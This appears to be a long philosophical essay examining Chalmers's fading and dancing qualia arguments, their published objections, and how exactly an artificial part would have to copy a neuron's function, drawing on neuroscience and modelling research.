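Chalmers describes the switch in the first person, as a change in *my* experience from red to blue. The main published objection to the argument, made by van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, is that he has not justified this description. They agree that one person could hardly miss such a change, but deny that Chalmers has shown any one person undergoes it.

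Van Heuveln and colleagues imagine Bob, who has a silicon duplicate of his visual cortex and a switch between the two. They call the whole system with the neural cortex connected CarboBob, and the whole system with the silicon cortex connected SiliBob. CarboBob sees a red apple and SiliBob sees a blue one. Flipping the switch produces a change of experience, because the system now connected has a different experience from the one connected before. An experience of change would require some system to experience this difference. Van Heuveln and colleagues accuse Chalmers of treating the two as the same thing. They suspect that he was misled by picturing the visual cortex as displaying colors to a spectator elsewhere in the brain, and they quote a passage of his in which colors dance before an "inner eye".

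They then ask what they call the Crucial Question, which is whether the newly connected system experiences any change when the switch moves. They say Chalmers needs the answer to be yes, and they give three reasons for answering no.

The first concerns memory. To experience a change of color, Bob must compare the present color with the one he remembers. Van Heuveln and colleagues hold that people recall a color by reactivating some of the machinery that produced the original experience, and in Bob's case that machinery is in the visual cortex. SiliBob therefore remembers the apple as having always been blue and notices no change.

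The second reason comes from an imagined case in which a switch destroys Bob's whole brain and instantly creates a copy in the other material. The new brain would be just the same if the old one had never existed, so its experience cannot include any awareness of what the old one felt. The third reason applies the same thought to the original case. Any experience of change must go with some physical state of SiliBob. But after the flip, he is in the same physical state as if the silicon cortex had always been connected, in which case he would have experienced no change.

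Chalmers can accept much of this, because the Crucial Question combines two questions that need different answers. The first is whether a single subject sees red and then blue, and his argument needs the answer to be yes. The second is whether it seems to that subject that the color has changed. Chalmers already says that on his opponents' hypothesis it will not seem so, and this is the result he finds absurd. All three of their reasons support that same answer to the second question.

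The objection therefore succeeds only if there is no single subject. Van Heuveln and colleagues mention that Bob's body might report on behalf of two individuals in turn, but they decline to argue for this because one can reasonably identify individuals either by their material or by their organization. Chalmers's limit on how much of the brain is replaced helps him here. At least nine-tenths of the brain stays in place, so if Bob has a headache that depends on those neurons, it continues through every flip. People do not normally think that a small implant turns a patient into somebody else, and it would be strange to make an exception for an implant that changes how a color looks. The switch that replaces the whole brain removes this continuity, so it resembles the cases Chalmers excluded when he refused to replace as much as half the brain.

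The point about memory is more damaging if one grants that Bob is a single person. Each flip changes the color he remembers along with the color he sees, which explains how he could see red, then blue, and not notice. His attention and reasoning are fine, and he is wrong only about how the apple looked a moment ago. Chalmers can answer that it would be bizarre to be so wrong about an experience one second old. It would be, but Joe's condition is worse, since he is wrong about what he is feeling now.

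### Objections to the equipment

Eric Schwitzgebel points out in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024) that a brain with a spare circuit and a switch is not quite the same system as a brain without them. If consciousness depends on the whole system, these additions might alter it, and then nothing follows from the fact that Chalmers saw red before the operation and Bill sees blue. Schwitzgebel calls this a quibble and moves on to whether a person would notice the switch through introspection.

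Strictly speaking, he is right, because functional organization covers what a system would do in other circumstances, which now include someone flipping the switch. But Chalmers can disconnect the spare circuit's inputs as well as its outputs, leaving it inert. To avoid his conclusion, an opponent would have to say that implanting this inert object changes its owner's experience without the owner noticing, which is no easier to believe than dancing qualia.

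In *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, Aides doubts that the two circuits would stay synchronized. If the brain works partly at random, they may soon reach different states, and rapid switching between them could produce a pattern that neither would produce alone. The subject might therefore notice the switching. Aides compares this to alternating the frames of two slightly different videos. Each looks normal alone, but a viewer may see that something is wrong with the mixture.

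A surgeon could keep the two circuits' states matched by copying the active circuit's state into the idle one just before each flip. Without that precaution, the subject might notice a disturbance, but it would come from the mismatch rather than the inversion. Two neural circuits that had drifted apart would cause the same disturbance even if both produced an experience of red.

Another objection, which Chalmers discusses in his book, is that surgery could produce dancing qualia without any silicon. Surgeons rewire the brain so that blue light puts its central areas into the state that red light used to cause, and they rewire everything downstream so that the person behaves exactly as before. The person's experience would almost certainly switch, but their behavior would not show it. Chalmers answers that the outputs of those central areas include retrieved memories and motor commands, which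 do not come in simple red and blue versions that a surgeon could swap. Working out the right outputs would probably take a simulation of the whole area, and then the simulation would be controlling the person. Even if some simpler rewiring worked, it would preserve only behavior. The central areas would be in a different state, so the person could have new thoughts about the change. Chalmers imagines that he would notice the switch and feel as if a puppeteer were interfering with his actions.

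### Whether qualia might be dancing already

Chalmers also argues that anyone who accepts dancing qualia must allow that everyone's color experiences may be dancing all the time. The molecules in a brain change from moment to moment. Evolution has presumably made the functions of neurons robust, because survival depends on them, but it had no reason to keep the underlying physical details constant. If experience depends on those details, it may change when they do. Someone who accepts dancing qualia can't object that people would notice, because they have already accepted that experience can change without the person noticing.

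This is a serious problem for the view that experience depends on unspecified physical details. A biological theory can do better if it specifies which property matters. For example, someone who thinks experience requires living cells can point out that cells stay alive while their molecules are replaced. Chalmers holds that function is the only principled place to draw a line, so the biological theorist needs to explain why life, or whatever the property is, should affect experience.

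Panpsychists, who hold that mind is a fundamental feature of the world and exists throughout it, may find this hard to accept. On the relevant version of panpsychism, physics describes only what particles do, and experience depends on what the particles are like in themselves. Chalmers has shown sympathy for both this idea and organizational invariance, but Miguel Ángel Sebastián argues in *What Panpsychists Should Reject* that the two are incompatible.

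Suppose a surgeon replaces someone's neurons with parts that are built very differently but do the same job. If the person's experience disappears or changes, organizational invariance is false. If it stays exactly the same, the nature and arrangement of the particles inside each part seem to make no difference to it, and panpsychism looks false. A panpsychist could answer that the particles make experience possible, while something else, such as organization, determines what it is like. Sebastián replies that this gives up the main appeal of panpsychism, which was that it explained why no true physical duplicate of this world could differ from it in experience. On the revised view, a duplicate made of the same kind of particles could still have inverted color experiences.

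His other argument sets the switch in an imaginary world that physicists could not tell apart from this one. It contains two kinds of basic particle that behave identically, but only one has the inner nature that experience requires. Marta's brain is made of that kind, and she has a terrible headache. A surgeon gives her a backup of the neurons responsible, made of the other kind. As the switch moves back and forth, her pain stops and starts, but she notices no change even though she is concentrating on it. A panpsychist has to admit that such a world is possible and, according to Sebastián, cannot know that this world is different. The panpsychist therefore has no grounds for dismissing dancing qualia as too implausible, and so no grounds for accepting organizational invariance.

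The argument about Marta is the weaker of the two. The evidence doesn't rule out her world, but a panpsychist can reject it as needlessly complicated, just as most people reject the hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago. Sebastián compares this reply to answering Hume's doubts about induction by saying that the sun will probably rise tomorrow. But by that standard, many ordinary scientific beliefs would be unjustified too.

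### Chalmers's change of ranking

In 1995 Chalmers called dancing qualia "an order of magnitude more difficult to accept" than fading qualia. Joe is out of touch with experiences that are merely dim, whereas the man at the switch fails to notice a sudden and striking change in his experience. The reversal that Mogensen reports had taken place by 2010, when Chalmers admitted that the dancing qualia argument is "something less than a reductio". Sebastián quotes this admission and connects the reversal with research on change blindness, the failure to notice large changes in a scene.

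Sebastián also records a reason that Chalmers gave in a conference discussion. Dancing qualia require only momentary errors, however large the change, and the massive switching at that moment is a good explanation for them, whereas fading qualia require huge errors that persist.

The difference in duration is real. Once the apple looks blue to him, the man who calls it "red" is no more wrong about his present experience than any other inverted isomorph. His mistake is to think that nothing has changed. It is less clear how the switching explains that mistake. The switching cannot startle or confuse him, because the circuits are designed so that it doesn't affect his thinking. He may miss the change because the rest of his brain receives the same signals from either circuit. But the same explanation would cover Joe's continuing error, since Joe's neurons also receive the same signals as before.

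The reversal also weakens the case for organizational invariance as Chalmers states it. The fading qualia argument supports only the claim that isomorphs have experience. The claim that their experience has exactly the same quality depends on the dancing qualia argument. Someone who agrees with Chalmers's later ranking should be much less sure that a ripe apple looks red to Robot than that it looks like anything.

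## How exact a copy of each neuron the arguments need

Both of Chalmers's arguments suppose that an artificial part does the same job as the neuron it replaces. But a neuron fires, releases chemicals, changes its connections with use, burns sugar and gives off heat. A chip must do some of this to replace the neuron, but if it did all of it, it would practically be a neuron. The arguments therefore have to distinguish what the chip must copy from what it may do differently. Chalmers's principle makes this distinction with the phrase "fine enough grain".

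### Why the grain must preserve judgments

Chalmers requires the copy to preserve enough detail to determine the person's behavioral dispositions. He thinks the neural level is probably detailed enough and that a coarser one might be. In *The Conscious Mind*, he also allows that a level below the neuron could turn out to be necessary, and says that behavior need only match to "some appropriate level of precision". Saying "pale" instead of "bright" is different behavior, but a word spoken a millisecond late presumably counts as the same behavior.

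The fading qualia argument depends on Joe praising the uniforms while they look dull to him. Suppose the chips were cruder, and by the halfway point Joe was complaining that the colors looked washed out. He would be right about his experience, like a patient who reports failing eyesight, and it could then fade to nothing without contradicting the noticing premise. Every step therefore has to preserve Joe's reports and judgments, along with his dispositions, meaning what he would say if someone asked. If he exclaimed at the right moments but had no answer when a friend asked him to compare scarlet with crimson, he would not be an isomorph.

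A description with few parts can still be detailed enough to determine behavior if those parts have enough states. For example, one can describe the visual cortex as a single part with a different state for every possible pattern of activity. That description could determine what the person says about an apple, while one with only two states, busy and quiet, could not.

Two systems that match at a fine grain normally also match at any coarser grain built from it, but the reverse does not hold. Organizational invariance is therefore a stronger claim at a coarser grain, because it covers more systems.

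### Five candidate grains

The table below lists levels of detail from coarse to fine. "Same" means the person behaves in a way the original might well have behaved. The verdicts are estimates, since nobody has replaced a human brain at any of these levels.

| Grain | What the duplicate copies | What it leaves out | After a second | After a day | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain region | Its overall level of activity | Which neurons are active, and when | Different | Different | Different |
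| Neuron as a spiking unit | When it fires, by a fixed rule | Diffusing chemicals, learning | Perhaps much the same | Different | Very different |
| Neuron with chemical signals and plasticity | Firing, chemical release, changes with use | Separate events in its branches | Probably the same | Probably the same | Doubtful if errors build up |
| Parts of neurons | Each branch and each connection | Individual molecules | Same | Same | Probably the same |
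| Molecules | Every molecular interaction | Nothing likely to matter to behavior | Same | Same | Same |

If the visual cortex passed on only its overall level of activity, the rest of the brain could not distinguish an apple from a lime. Chalmers says that at such a coarse level of description, the mechanisms behind behavior "fall between the cracks".

At the next level of detail, a neuron is a device that receives brief electrical pulses, called spikes, and sends out its own spike when enough of them arrive together. If the rule for firing never changes, the person might finish a sentence but would probably remember nothing of the conversation the next day, because lasting memory depends largely on plasticity, the capacity of neurons and their connections to change with use.

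It is less obvious how soon the lack of plasticity matters. Rosa Cao (2022) argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that the brain's functions put tight limits on what could perform them. She grants that one may perhaps ignore plasticity over hundreds of milliseconds, although even then a neuron's adjustments to itself may help keep the system stable. She also counts a neuron's internal changes as part of its output, because they alter how it will respond later. By that standard, a chip with a fixed rule is a poor copy even in the first second, before anyone could detect the difference from the outside.

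Chalmers says that his argument requires isomorphism only "for a few seconds", in reply to the worry that a chip would have no room to store the chemicals it must release. That is long enough to ask what Joe is experiencing at the game, but if Robot matches Chalmers for five seconds and then goes wrong, the argument supports only five seconds of experience. Someone who hopes to live for forty years as an emulation needs a copy detailed enough to include learning.

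The fourth grain is there because the neuron may not be the right unit. Cao points out that a single dendrite, one of the branches on which a neuron receives signals, can produce local spikes and release chemicals without affecting the cell body. To reproduce these local effects, a chip would need an output for each branch rather than one for the whole neuron, but its insides could be nothing like a neuron's.

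### A chemical that the chip does not release

Suppose neuron A has a synapse, a junction for passing signals, onto neuron B. When A fires rapidly, it also releases a chemical that drifts through the fluid between cells and reaches neuron C, with which A has no synapse. The gas nitric oxide is a real signal of roughly this kind. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that C normally fires when five spikes reach it together, but needs only four for half a second after the chemical arrives.

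A surgeon replaces A with a chip that follows A's rule for firing exactly but releases no chemical. A burst of spikes reaches the chip, which fires rapidly, just as A would have, so B receives the same spikes as before. Without the chemical, C does not become more sensitive. When four spikes reach C a moment later, it stays silent, whereas in the unaltered brain it would have fired. The neurons that C connects to therefore miss a spike. If one of them connects back to the chip, the chip receives different input than A would have and soon fires at different times, even though it still follows A's rule exactly.

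Neuron C now behaves differently even though the surgeon has not touched it. Chalmers's reply to Searle about the trapped patient therefore no longer works, because it relied on every surviving neuron firing as it would have in the unaltered brain.

One missing spike would rarely change what anyone says, but the surgeon repeats the omission billions of times. Halfway through, the patient might be confused, say that the colors look flat, or have lost consciousness altogether. None of these outcomes would count against organizational invariance, and a patient who stayed cheerful and talkative wouldn't confirm it either, because the argument requires every step to preserve functional organization and the first chip already failed to do so.

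Chalmers's own chips avoid the problem because they release chemicals too. Once a chip has replaced C as well, the chemical is no longer needed, provided that something else makes C's chip more sensitive at the right moment and for the right length of time. A wire from one chip to the other may not be enough. If several cells release the chemical, its concentration at C depends on all of them and on how fast it spreads, so the state of the fluid between the cells matters. We can still apply Chalmers's definition by counting small volumes of fluid as components too, much as he does with glial cells.

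Özkural (2018), in *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, suggests that a prosthesis that reproduced all of the brain's electrical signaling very accurately might still miss part of experience, if biochemical events are themselves part of experience. This differs from the previous worry about chemicals because C still fires when it should, the device having somehow made up for the missing chemical. The worry here is that the chemical contributed something to experience besides its effects. The fading qualia argument does apply to this case, since a patient whose colors became dull while every remaining neuron fired as before would be in the same position as Joe.

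### When only the behavior matches

A duplicate can also behave like the original without sharing its organization. Suppose the surgeon replaces the whole visual cortex with a device that sends the same signals down every outgoing fiber at the same moments but works differently inside. The person behaves as before. Mogensen notes that replacing parts larger than single neurons might satisfy Chalmers's definition, since the replacements could preserve the person's behavioral capacities.

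At the limit, this gives a description in which the whole brain is one part with an enormous number of states. Such a description determines behavior, and so does Ned Block's giant look-up table. If the grain clause required only a description that determines behavior, the table would count as an isomorph of a person.

Chalmers closes this gap later in his book, where he defines what it takes for a physical system to run a computation. He contrasts two kinds of abstract machine. The state of a *finite-state automaton* has no internal structure, and the machine's rules simply say which state follows which. The state of a *combinatorial-state automaton* is a list of values,

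[S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ],

and the rules govern each value separately. Every finite machine with structured states has an unstructured counterpart that gives the same outputs. Chalmers identifies functional organization with the structured kind, and he stipulates that each element of the list must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. Block's table has no separate regions that affect one another as neurons do, so it is not an isomorph.

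That keeps the table outside the principle of organizational invariance, but the reasoning behind the fading qualia argument might still apply to it. There seems to be a way to get from a brain to a giant table by small steps that preserve behavior, though Chalmers doubted it. In the fully replaced brain, each chip can use its own look-up table, as he allows. We could merge two neighboring chips into one, with a single table for the pair, and then absorb the other chips one at a time, without changing behavior, until one table runs the whole body.

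Suppose the table has replaced only the visual cortex, and the subject forms her judgments elsewhere in the brain. Those other areas still work as before and receive the same signals, so she judges that the uniforms are bright red. If her visual experience has faded, she is as badly mistaken as Joe. Chalmers's point that systems which merely behave alike need not share judgments doesn't apply here, because the brain areas that form her judgments are all intact.

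Chalmers could deny that the case is naturally possible, and he would be right about a literal lookup table. Cao quotes the neuroscientist David Marr's estimate that the brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells. Ten thousand inputs, each either on or off, can occur in about 10 to the power of 3,010 combinations, while the visible universe has only about 10 to the power of 80 atoms. A table listing a single neuron's response to every combination therefore could not exist, and Chalmers's chips would have to compute their responses. But a compact visual processor with an unfamiliar internal design would raise the same problem, and nothing so obvious rules that out.

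Chalmers must then either allow that a rational person could be this wrong about what she sees, which would give up the noticing premise, or accept that she sees as vividly as ever even though part of her brain is now organized differently. The second option suits him better, because he argues elsewhere in the book that experience would probably survive gradual changes to a person's organization if they stayed rational and kept most of their beliefs about their experience. But then the neural grain has no special importance, since any grain that preserves the subject's judgments would do.

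The argument does not show that a system run by one giant table would be conscious. As the merging reaches the parts of the brain that form judgments, the judgments may disappear along with the experience, leaving no one with false beliefs about what they experience. Given this possibility and the isomorphism requirement, the argument does not prove that everything that talks like a person is conscious. But it does support more than organizational invariance at the level of neurons. Someone who is certain that a person with a strangely organized visual processor would see nothing has a reason to reject the noticing premise.

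### Too coarse or too fine

Many kinds of device can match a neuron at a coarse grain, but they may lose functions that matter, as the chip without the chemical did. A duplicate that matches the neuron at a very fine grain will lose none of them, but perhaps only living tissue can match it that closely.

Cao presses the second problem by quoting William Lycan's remark that "neuron" can be as much a functional description as "pain". She says that a very fine-grained functionalism pushes us toward a biologically chauvinistic theory of the mind. She also compares silicon with color. The brain's grayish pink is not one of its functions, so a green duplicate would be just as good. But there may be no green materials that could do everything a brain does, in which case the laws of nature rule out a green duplicate even though color is irrelevant to the mind. The laws of nature might rule out a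 silicon duplicate in the same way, even if being made of silicon is itself irrelevant to the mind.

Cao doubts that a non-living isomorph could exist, whereas on the biological theory of consciousness one could exist but would feel nothing. She says her argument is compatible with organizational invariance, which is only a claim about what an isomorph would experience if one existed. If she is right, though, the principle loses most of its interest, because there could be no silicon isomorphs for it to apply to.

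A copy is also unlikely to need to match a neuron at the finest grain, since molecules in the brain come and go while the person carries on seeing red. Cao quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who compares the patterns that matter in a nervous system to the spiral of a tornado, which stays the same while the details beneath it change. Chirimuuta calls for descriptions at an intermediate level. Cao is not sure that such intermediate patterns could occur in other materials. That depends on how much of what a neuron's chemistry does could be done by nothing else, which is a question for biology.

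How exact the copy must be may also depend on how much one wants to preserve. Cao reports a warning from the philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale against describing mental states coarsely and brains finely. A loose enough description of a person and an octopus makes both their pains and their brains alike, while a detailed one shows differences in both. Organizational invariance is the claim that a functional copy would have experiences of *exactly* the same quality, so the copy must be detailed enough to capture every functional difference that affects experience. A coarser copy might still have a headache, but the headache might feel slightly different.

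### Approximate copies

Any real emulation would be an approximation. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, goes further and says the idea of a perfect functional duplicate in different hardware does not really make sense. Functional similarity comes in degrees. Even a process that takes a millisecond longer in the duplicate makes it slightly different, and he sees no answer to how exact the timing must be for a duplicate to be "perfect". During a gradual replacement, such differences would accumulate in both the brain and behavior. He concludes there is no reason to believe experience would be unaffected.

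When Godfrey-Smith presented this material in a talk, Chalmers referred him to a passage in *The Conscious Mind* about noise. Random fluctuations limit the brain's precision, and Chalmers puts the limit, for illustration, at one part in 10 billion. A duplicate slightly more accurate than that is as precise as the brain. It may not do what the brain would have done on a given occasion, because small differences can grow, but it will do something the brain *might* have done if the noise had been slightly different. Chalmers concludes that for duplicating cognitive capacities "a close approximation is as good as the real thing".

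That conclusion is about capacities, but by definition an isomorph must also be in corresponding states at the same time, and a noisy duplicate soon won't be. The fading qualia argument can be adapted by comparing Joe with Chalmers as he might have been at the game if the noise had gone differently, rather than as he actually is. That possible Chalmers also sees bright uniforms and says so. If Joe makes the same judgments while seeing only dull ones, he is as mistaken as in the original argument.

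Godfrey-Smith replies that comparing single operations misses what happens over time. A neuron's own activity keeps changing the rules it follows, so the effects of small differences compound.

Whether this is a serious problem depends on the kind of error. Suppose that a signal passes through a hundred neurons in a row, and that the delay at each one naturally varies by about 0.1 milliseconds in either direction (again, the figures are invented). Independent variations partly cancel out, so the total delay varies by only about 1 millisecond (0.1 times the square root of 100). If a chip that was always 0.1 milliseconds late replaced each neuron, the signal would arrive 10 milliseconds late, far outside the original chain's range. Checking the chips one at a time would not reveal the fault, because each is well within its neuron's normal range. Chalmers recognizes the danger of this kind of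 consistent error, or bias, and suggests imitating the noise itself to much greater precision than the brain's own. Learning would need the same care. A duplicate whose learning rule was right on average would grow into someone the original might have become, but a slight bias in the rule could make it drift steadily away from the original.

Still, small functional differences are not enough to defend the view that experience fades. Imagine that the half-replaced spectator speaks ten milliseconds later and raises his arm a millimeter higher than Chalmers would. If his experience has nearly gone and he still believes that it is dazzling, he is wrong about nearly all of it, and these small differences don't make his belief more accurate. An opponent needs functional changes large enough to make the spectator's judgments fade along with his experience. Godfrey-Smith is right that strict functional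 sameness is unattainable, but the fading qualia argument does not require it.

The arguments give much less support to the claim that a cruder emulation would be conscious. If the emulation copies spikes but omits slow chemical signals, some patients in the series leading to it might say, correctly, that their experience was fading. This could have happened even if the final emulation spoke fluently, because its engineers might have adjusted it until it talked like the original. But failing to match the original is not evidence that an emulation feels nothing. No two people match neuron for neuron, and people remain conscious after drinking coffee, although it interferes with chemical signaling throughout the brain.

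*Is the mind a program?* separates two claims that this difference affects. The first is that a simulation of a brain would be conscious if it were detailed enough, with no limit on the detail. The second is that a coarse-grained simulation that could run in real time on a computer small enough to fit on the Earth would have the same experience as the brain. Chalmers's arguments bear most directly on the first claim. Extending them to the second would require showing that the omitted details make little difference to what the person would judge about their own experience.

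## Whether an artificial part could do a neuron's job

Chalmers's chips have to affect the rest of the brain just as the original neurons would have. Critics suspect that this seems possible only because people picture neurons too simply. In *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, Alfredo Parra (2025) calls these simplified neurons "cartoon neurons", a term borrowed from the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff. A cartoon neuron is a switch that takes in signals from its neighbors and either fires or doesn't.

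Chalmers's chips release chemicals as well as acting as switches. Critics therefore need to show not just that neurons are complicated, but that they affect their surroundings in ways that only a neuron, or something very like one, could reproduce.

### Rosa Cao's case

Cao makes the most detailed case for this in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*. The case rests largely on the many jobs a neuron does at once.

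Some of these jobs involve signals that do not travel along fibers. Nitric oxide is a gas that passes through cell membranes, so a neuron can respond to it anywhere in its interior. Blood vessels also release it, and it acts on nearby nerve fibers. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) takes up Cao's example in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* and says that a silicon replacement would have to detect the gas at an infeasible number of places.

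A chip replacing a neuron might need roughly 10,000 sensors for nitric oxide. The gas crosses a micrometer (a thousandth of a millimeter) in well under a millisecond, so its concentration evens out quickly over such distances unless something keeps producing it. The estimate therefore assumes one sensor per micrometer, along about a centimeter of branches. That is a lot of sensors, but the chip would need about as many contacts anyway to replace the neuron's connections.

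A harder problem is that one mechanism often has several functions. Dopamine, for example, plays a part in learning from rewards, cognitive control and regulating blood flow. A chip that sent the reward signal over a wire would not affect blood vessels. ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel, also carries signals between cells, and so does adenosine, which forms when ATP breaks down. Cao notes that guanosine, a chemical relative of adenosine, also acts on neurons, but its effects only partly overlap with adenosine's, so it would make a poor substitute.

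Evolution tends to produce tangles like this because it builds new functions on top of what is already there. Seth describes a similar result in electronics, where Adrian Thompson used an artificial version of natural selection to configure reprogrammable chips. Some of the resulting circuits depended on where their components sat relative to the chip's power supply, and others on the temperature of the room. Anyone who copied only the wiring diagram would have missed something the circuit needed.

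Neurons also depend on the tissue around them. Cao points out that neurons in a dish develop unusual sets of receptors because they encounter different growth factors, and that neurons in brain slices often fall into rhythms that researchers rarely see in living animals. No neuron survives without glia. In fruit flies, glial cells called astrocytes directly control some behavior, including the startle response. A half-replaced brain could therefore go wrong even if every spike arrived on time. If the chips supplied no growth factors, the remaining neurons might grow different receptors and respond differently to the same signals.

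Size and speed also limit what an artificial part could do. Simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation, so a chip that worked out a neuron's behavior molecule by molecule would be far too slow to keep up. The brain doesn't need this computation because the chemical reactions actually take place in it. Cao made that point to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, according to the notes in *A conversation with Professor Rosa Cao, August 7, 2019*. She added that a model containing only the processes that matter for some set of tasks might need little computation, but that nobody has a principled way to pick out those processes.

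This concession is significant because it suggests that part of the difficulty is our ignorance about which details matter, not a law of nature that rules out artificial neurons. Research could reduce that ignorance.

### Metabolism and brain waves

Godfrey-Smith argued as early as 2016 that replacement would change both the brain and behavior. In Seth's summary of that version, the changes would come from metabolism and electromagnetic fields as well as timing. Seth also cites 2023 work by Chintaluri and Vogels, which showed that some spikes protect a neuron against a buildup of damaging oxygen compounds. He concludes that a neuron's firing cannot be separated from its metabolism.

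A chip has no such compounds to get rid of, but the neuron it replaces would have sent those protective spikes to its neighbors. To send the same spikes, the chip would have to keep track of how much damage the neuron would have faced. This adds a calculation, but it doesn't obviously require the chip to have a metabolism.

In his 2023 talk, Godfrey-Smith put more weight on brain waves, the large-scale electrical rhythms that electrodes on the scalp can pick up. These come largely from ions moving across cell membranes in flows too weak to set off a spike, so a chip that reproduced only spikes would leave them out. He thinks the combination of these rhythms with signals between cells is central to the biology of experience.

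His evidence comes partly from fruit flies. In one experiment, researchers showed flies a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates. The flies' brain activity normally matched the flicker of the large object, which flies tend to prefer. The researchers then used light to activate a reward circuit in the flies' brains to associate the small object with reward. The flies became more likely to attend to the small object, and a faster rhythm that their brains produce on their own synchronized with its flicker.

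This links the rhythm to attention, but it does not separate the rhythm's contribution from that of the neurons firing at the same time. Ned Block put another difficulty to Godfrey-Smith. Electric lights constantly expose people to flicker, which might be expected to disturb these rhythms, yet the flicker has no obvious effect on their experience. Godfrey-Smith called this a good question and left it open.

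If the rhythms do matter, an artificial part could help to sustain them by driving the same currents through the surrounding fluid. Godfrey-Smith allows that a conscious artificial system might not have to be alive or made of the same materials as an animal, but he says it would need hardware more like a brain than today's computers are.

Seth goes further and defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living systems are conscious, although he allows that life need not be based on carbon. He also draws on the theory that organisms act to keep their sensory input predictable. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's biological approach but rejects using this theory to develop it. A male funnel-web spider would meet the fewest surprises by staying in his den, but then he would never mate. Johannes Kleiner,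 in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, adds that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems.

These disagreements matter for the replacement scenario because, without knowing which biological process experience needs, we can't tell whether an artificial part would lack it.

### How large a network it takes to imitate one neuron

Researchers have measured some of a neuron's complexity by asking how many cartoon neurons it takes to imitate a realistic one. A common version of the cartoon neuron fires with probability

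P = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)),

where each *x* is 1 if that input is active and 0 if it isn't, each *w* is the strength of an input, and *b* sets how readily the unit fires without any input. It is more likely to fire than not when the sum in the inner brackets is above zero.

No choice of strengths will make this unit fire when exactly one of two inputs is active and stay silent otherwise. To fire for either input alone, it needs b + w₁ and b + w₂ to be positive, so their sum, 2b + w₁ + w₂, is positive too. To stay silent without input, it needs a negative b. That makes b + w₁ + w₂ larger than 2b + w₁ + w₂, so the unit also fires when both inputs are active. Real dendrites seem able to respond to exactly one of two inputs. *Dendrites and Efficiency* (2023) describes dendritic spikes that are largest when the input is just strong enough to trigger them and become smaller as the input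 grows.

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) trained networks of simple units to reproduce the output of a detailed computer model of a cortical neuron, millisecond by millisecond. The results depended heavily on whether the model included NMDA channels, which let current through only if a chemical signal arrives while the membrane is already excited. The table compares their results with a 2003 estimate by Poirazi and Mel.

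| What the network imitated | What it had to match | Network needed |
|---|---|---|
| A simple model neuron without branches | Output at each millisecond | One hidden unit |
| A detailed cortical neuron without NMDA channels | Output at each millisecond | One hidden layer |
| The same neuron with NMDA channels | Output at each millisecond | Seven layers |
| A cortical neuron in the 2003 work | Average firing rate | At least two layers |

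The researchers' institute, ELSC, estimates in *In the Spotlight* that it takes about 600 to 900 artificial neurons to imitate one cortical neuron. Human neurons may need more. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) compared models of human and rat cells and found that networks of every depth imitated the human cell less accurately than the rat cell. It attributes this to the human cell's larger and more complex branches and its steeper response to NMDA.

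These figures depend heavily on how researchers set up the imitation. According to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* (2023), the seven-layer network has 9.2 million adjustable numbers, but a four-layer network performs almost as well. The paper's own four-layer network has 31 million, mainly because it divides time into steps of 0.2 milliseconds instead of 1 millisecond.

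Even 9.2 million numbers would be hard to fit in the space available to one neuron. At one byte each, they take up about 74 million bits. Fast memory on a modern chip needs roughly 0.02 square micrometers per bit, so storing them would take about 1.5 square millimeters. If a brain of 1.2 liters contains a hundred billion neurons, each neuron has a cube about 23 micrometers wide, and the memory would cover one face of that cube nearly 3,000 times over. A surgeon could instead keep the processors outside the skull, as in Moravec's scene, and leave only the contacts in the brain. A more efficient design might also need far less memory.

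The more important limitation is that the networks imitated a computer model of a neuron rather than a living cell. The model included the neuron's branches and several kinds of ion channel, but left out diffusing gases, glia and learning. The result cannot show that neurons do anything a computer can't, because the networks were copying a computer program. It does show that a single, highly simplified artificial neuron would be a poor replacement for a real one.

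Recordings from living brains suggest that simpler parts might be enough. Christopher Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, examined several brain regions and species and found that the separate effects of a neuron's inputs explain most of the variability in its activity. His models leave out interactions between inputs and are equivalent to the logistic unit described above.

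Both results can be right, because Lynn's models describe what neurons did while researchers recorded them, whereas Beniaguev and colleagues tested their networks on a barrage of inputs. A good fit to ordinary activity is not enough for an isomorph, which must also match what a neuron would do in unusual conditions. But Lynn also found that the inferred network is highly redundant and robust to disturbance. If so, slightly inaccurate parts might leave a person's judgments largely unchanged, as the fading qualia argument requires.

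### An electronic neuron in a living circuit

In 2000, Attila Szűcs and colleagues reported connecting an electronic neuron to living ones in a small lobster circuit that produces the rhythm for moving part of the stomach. They built the analog device to fire in bursts like the lobster's own cells, and linked it to living neurons through electrodes so that each could change the other's voltage. When the living neurons had lost their normal rhythm, connecting the electronic neuron restored it.

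The device reproduced the cell's changing voltage and its bursts. It did not release chemicals or respond to them, although chemicals that reach this circuit in a living lobster can change its rhythm considerably. The experiment shows that living neurons can work with an electronic device, but restoring a rhythm is much easier than producing an isomorph, because a circuit can keep a good rhythm even if its neurons fire at somewhat different times than they otherwise would.

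### Parra's claims about physical fields

Parra's essay, which draws on a video by Andrés Gómez-Emilsson, makes a claim about neurons and a more radical one about physics. Parra once used the idea of artificial neurons as a reason to care about digital minds, but now thinks the idea fails under scrutiny.

According to Parra, neurons do much that simplified models of them leave out. One example is ephaptic coupling, in which neurons influence their neighbors without a synapse, through the electric field their activity creates. Parra argues that anyone who wants to ignore such processes should have to show that these don't matter. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether a better artificial part could sense the local field and contribute to it.

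Parra thinks no artificial part could do a neuron's job fast enough. Electromagnetic effects spread almost instantly, and a device that works differently might produce the right output too late, like a self-driving car that takes seconds to recognize a pedestrian. Simulating even a simple system beyond a certain level of detail could take longer than the age of the universe.

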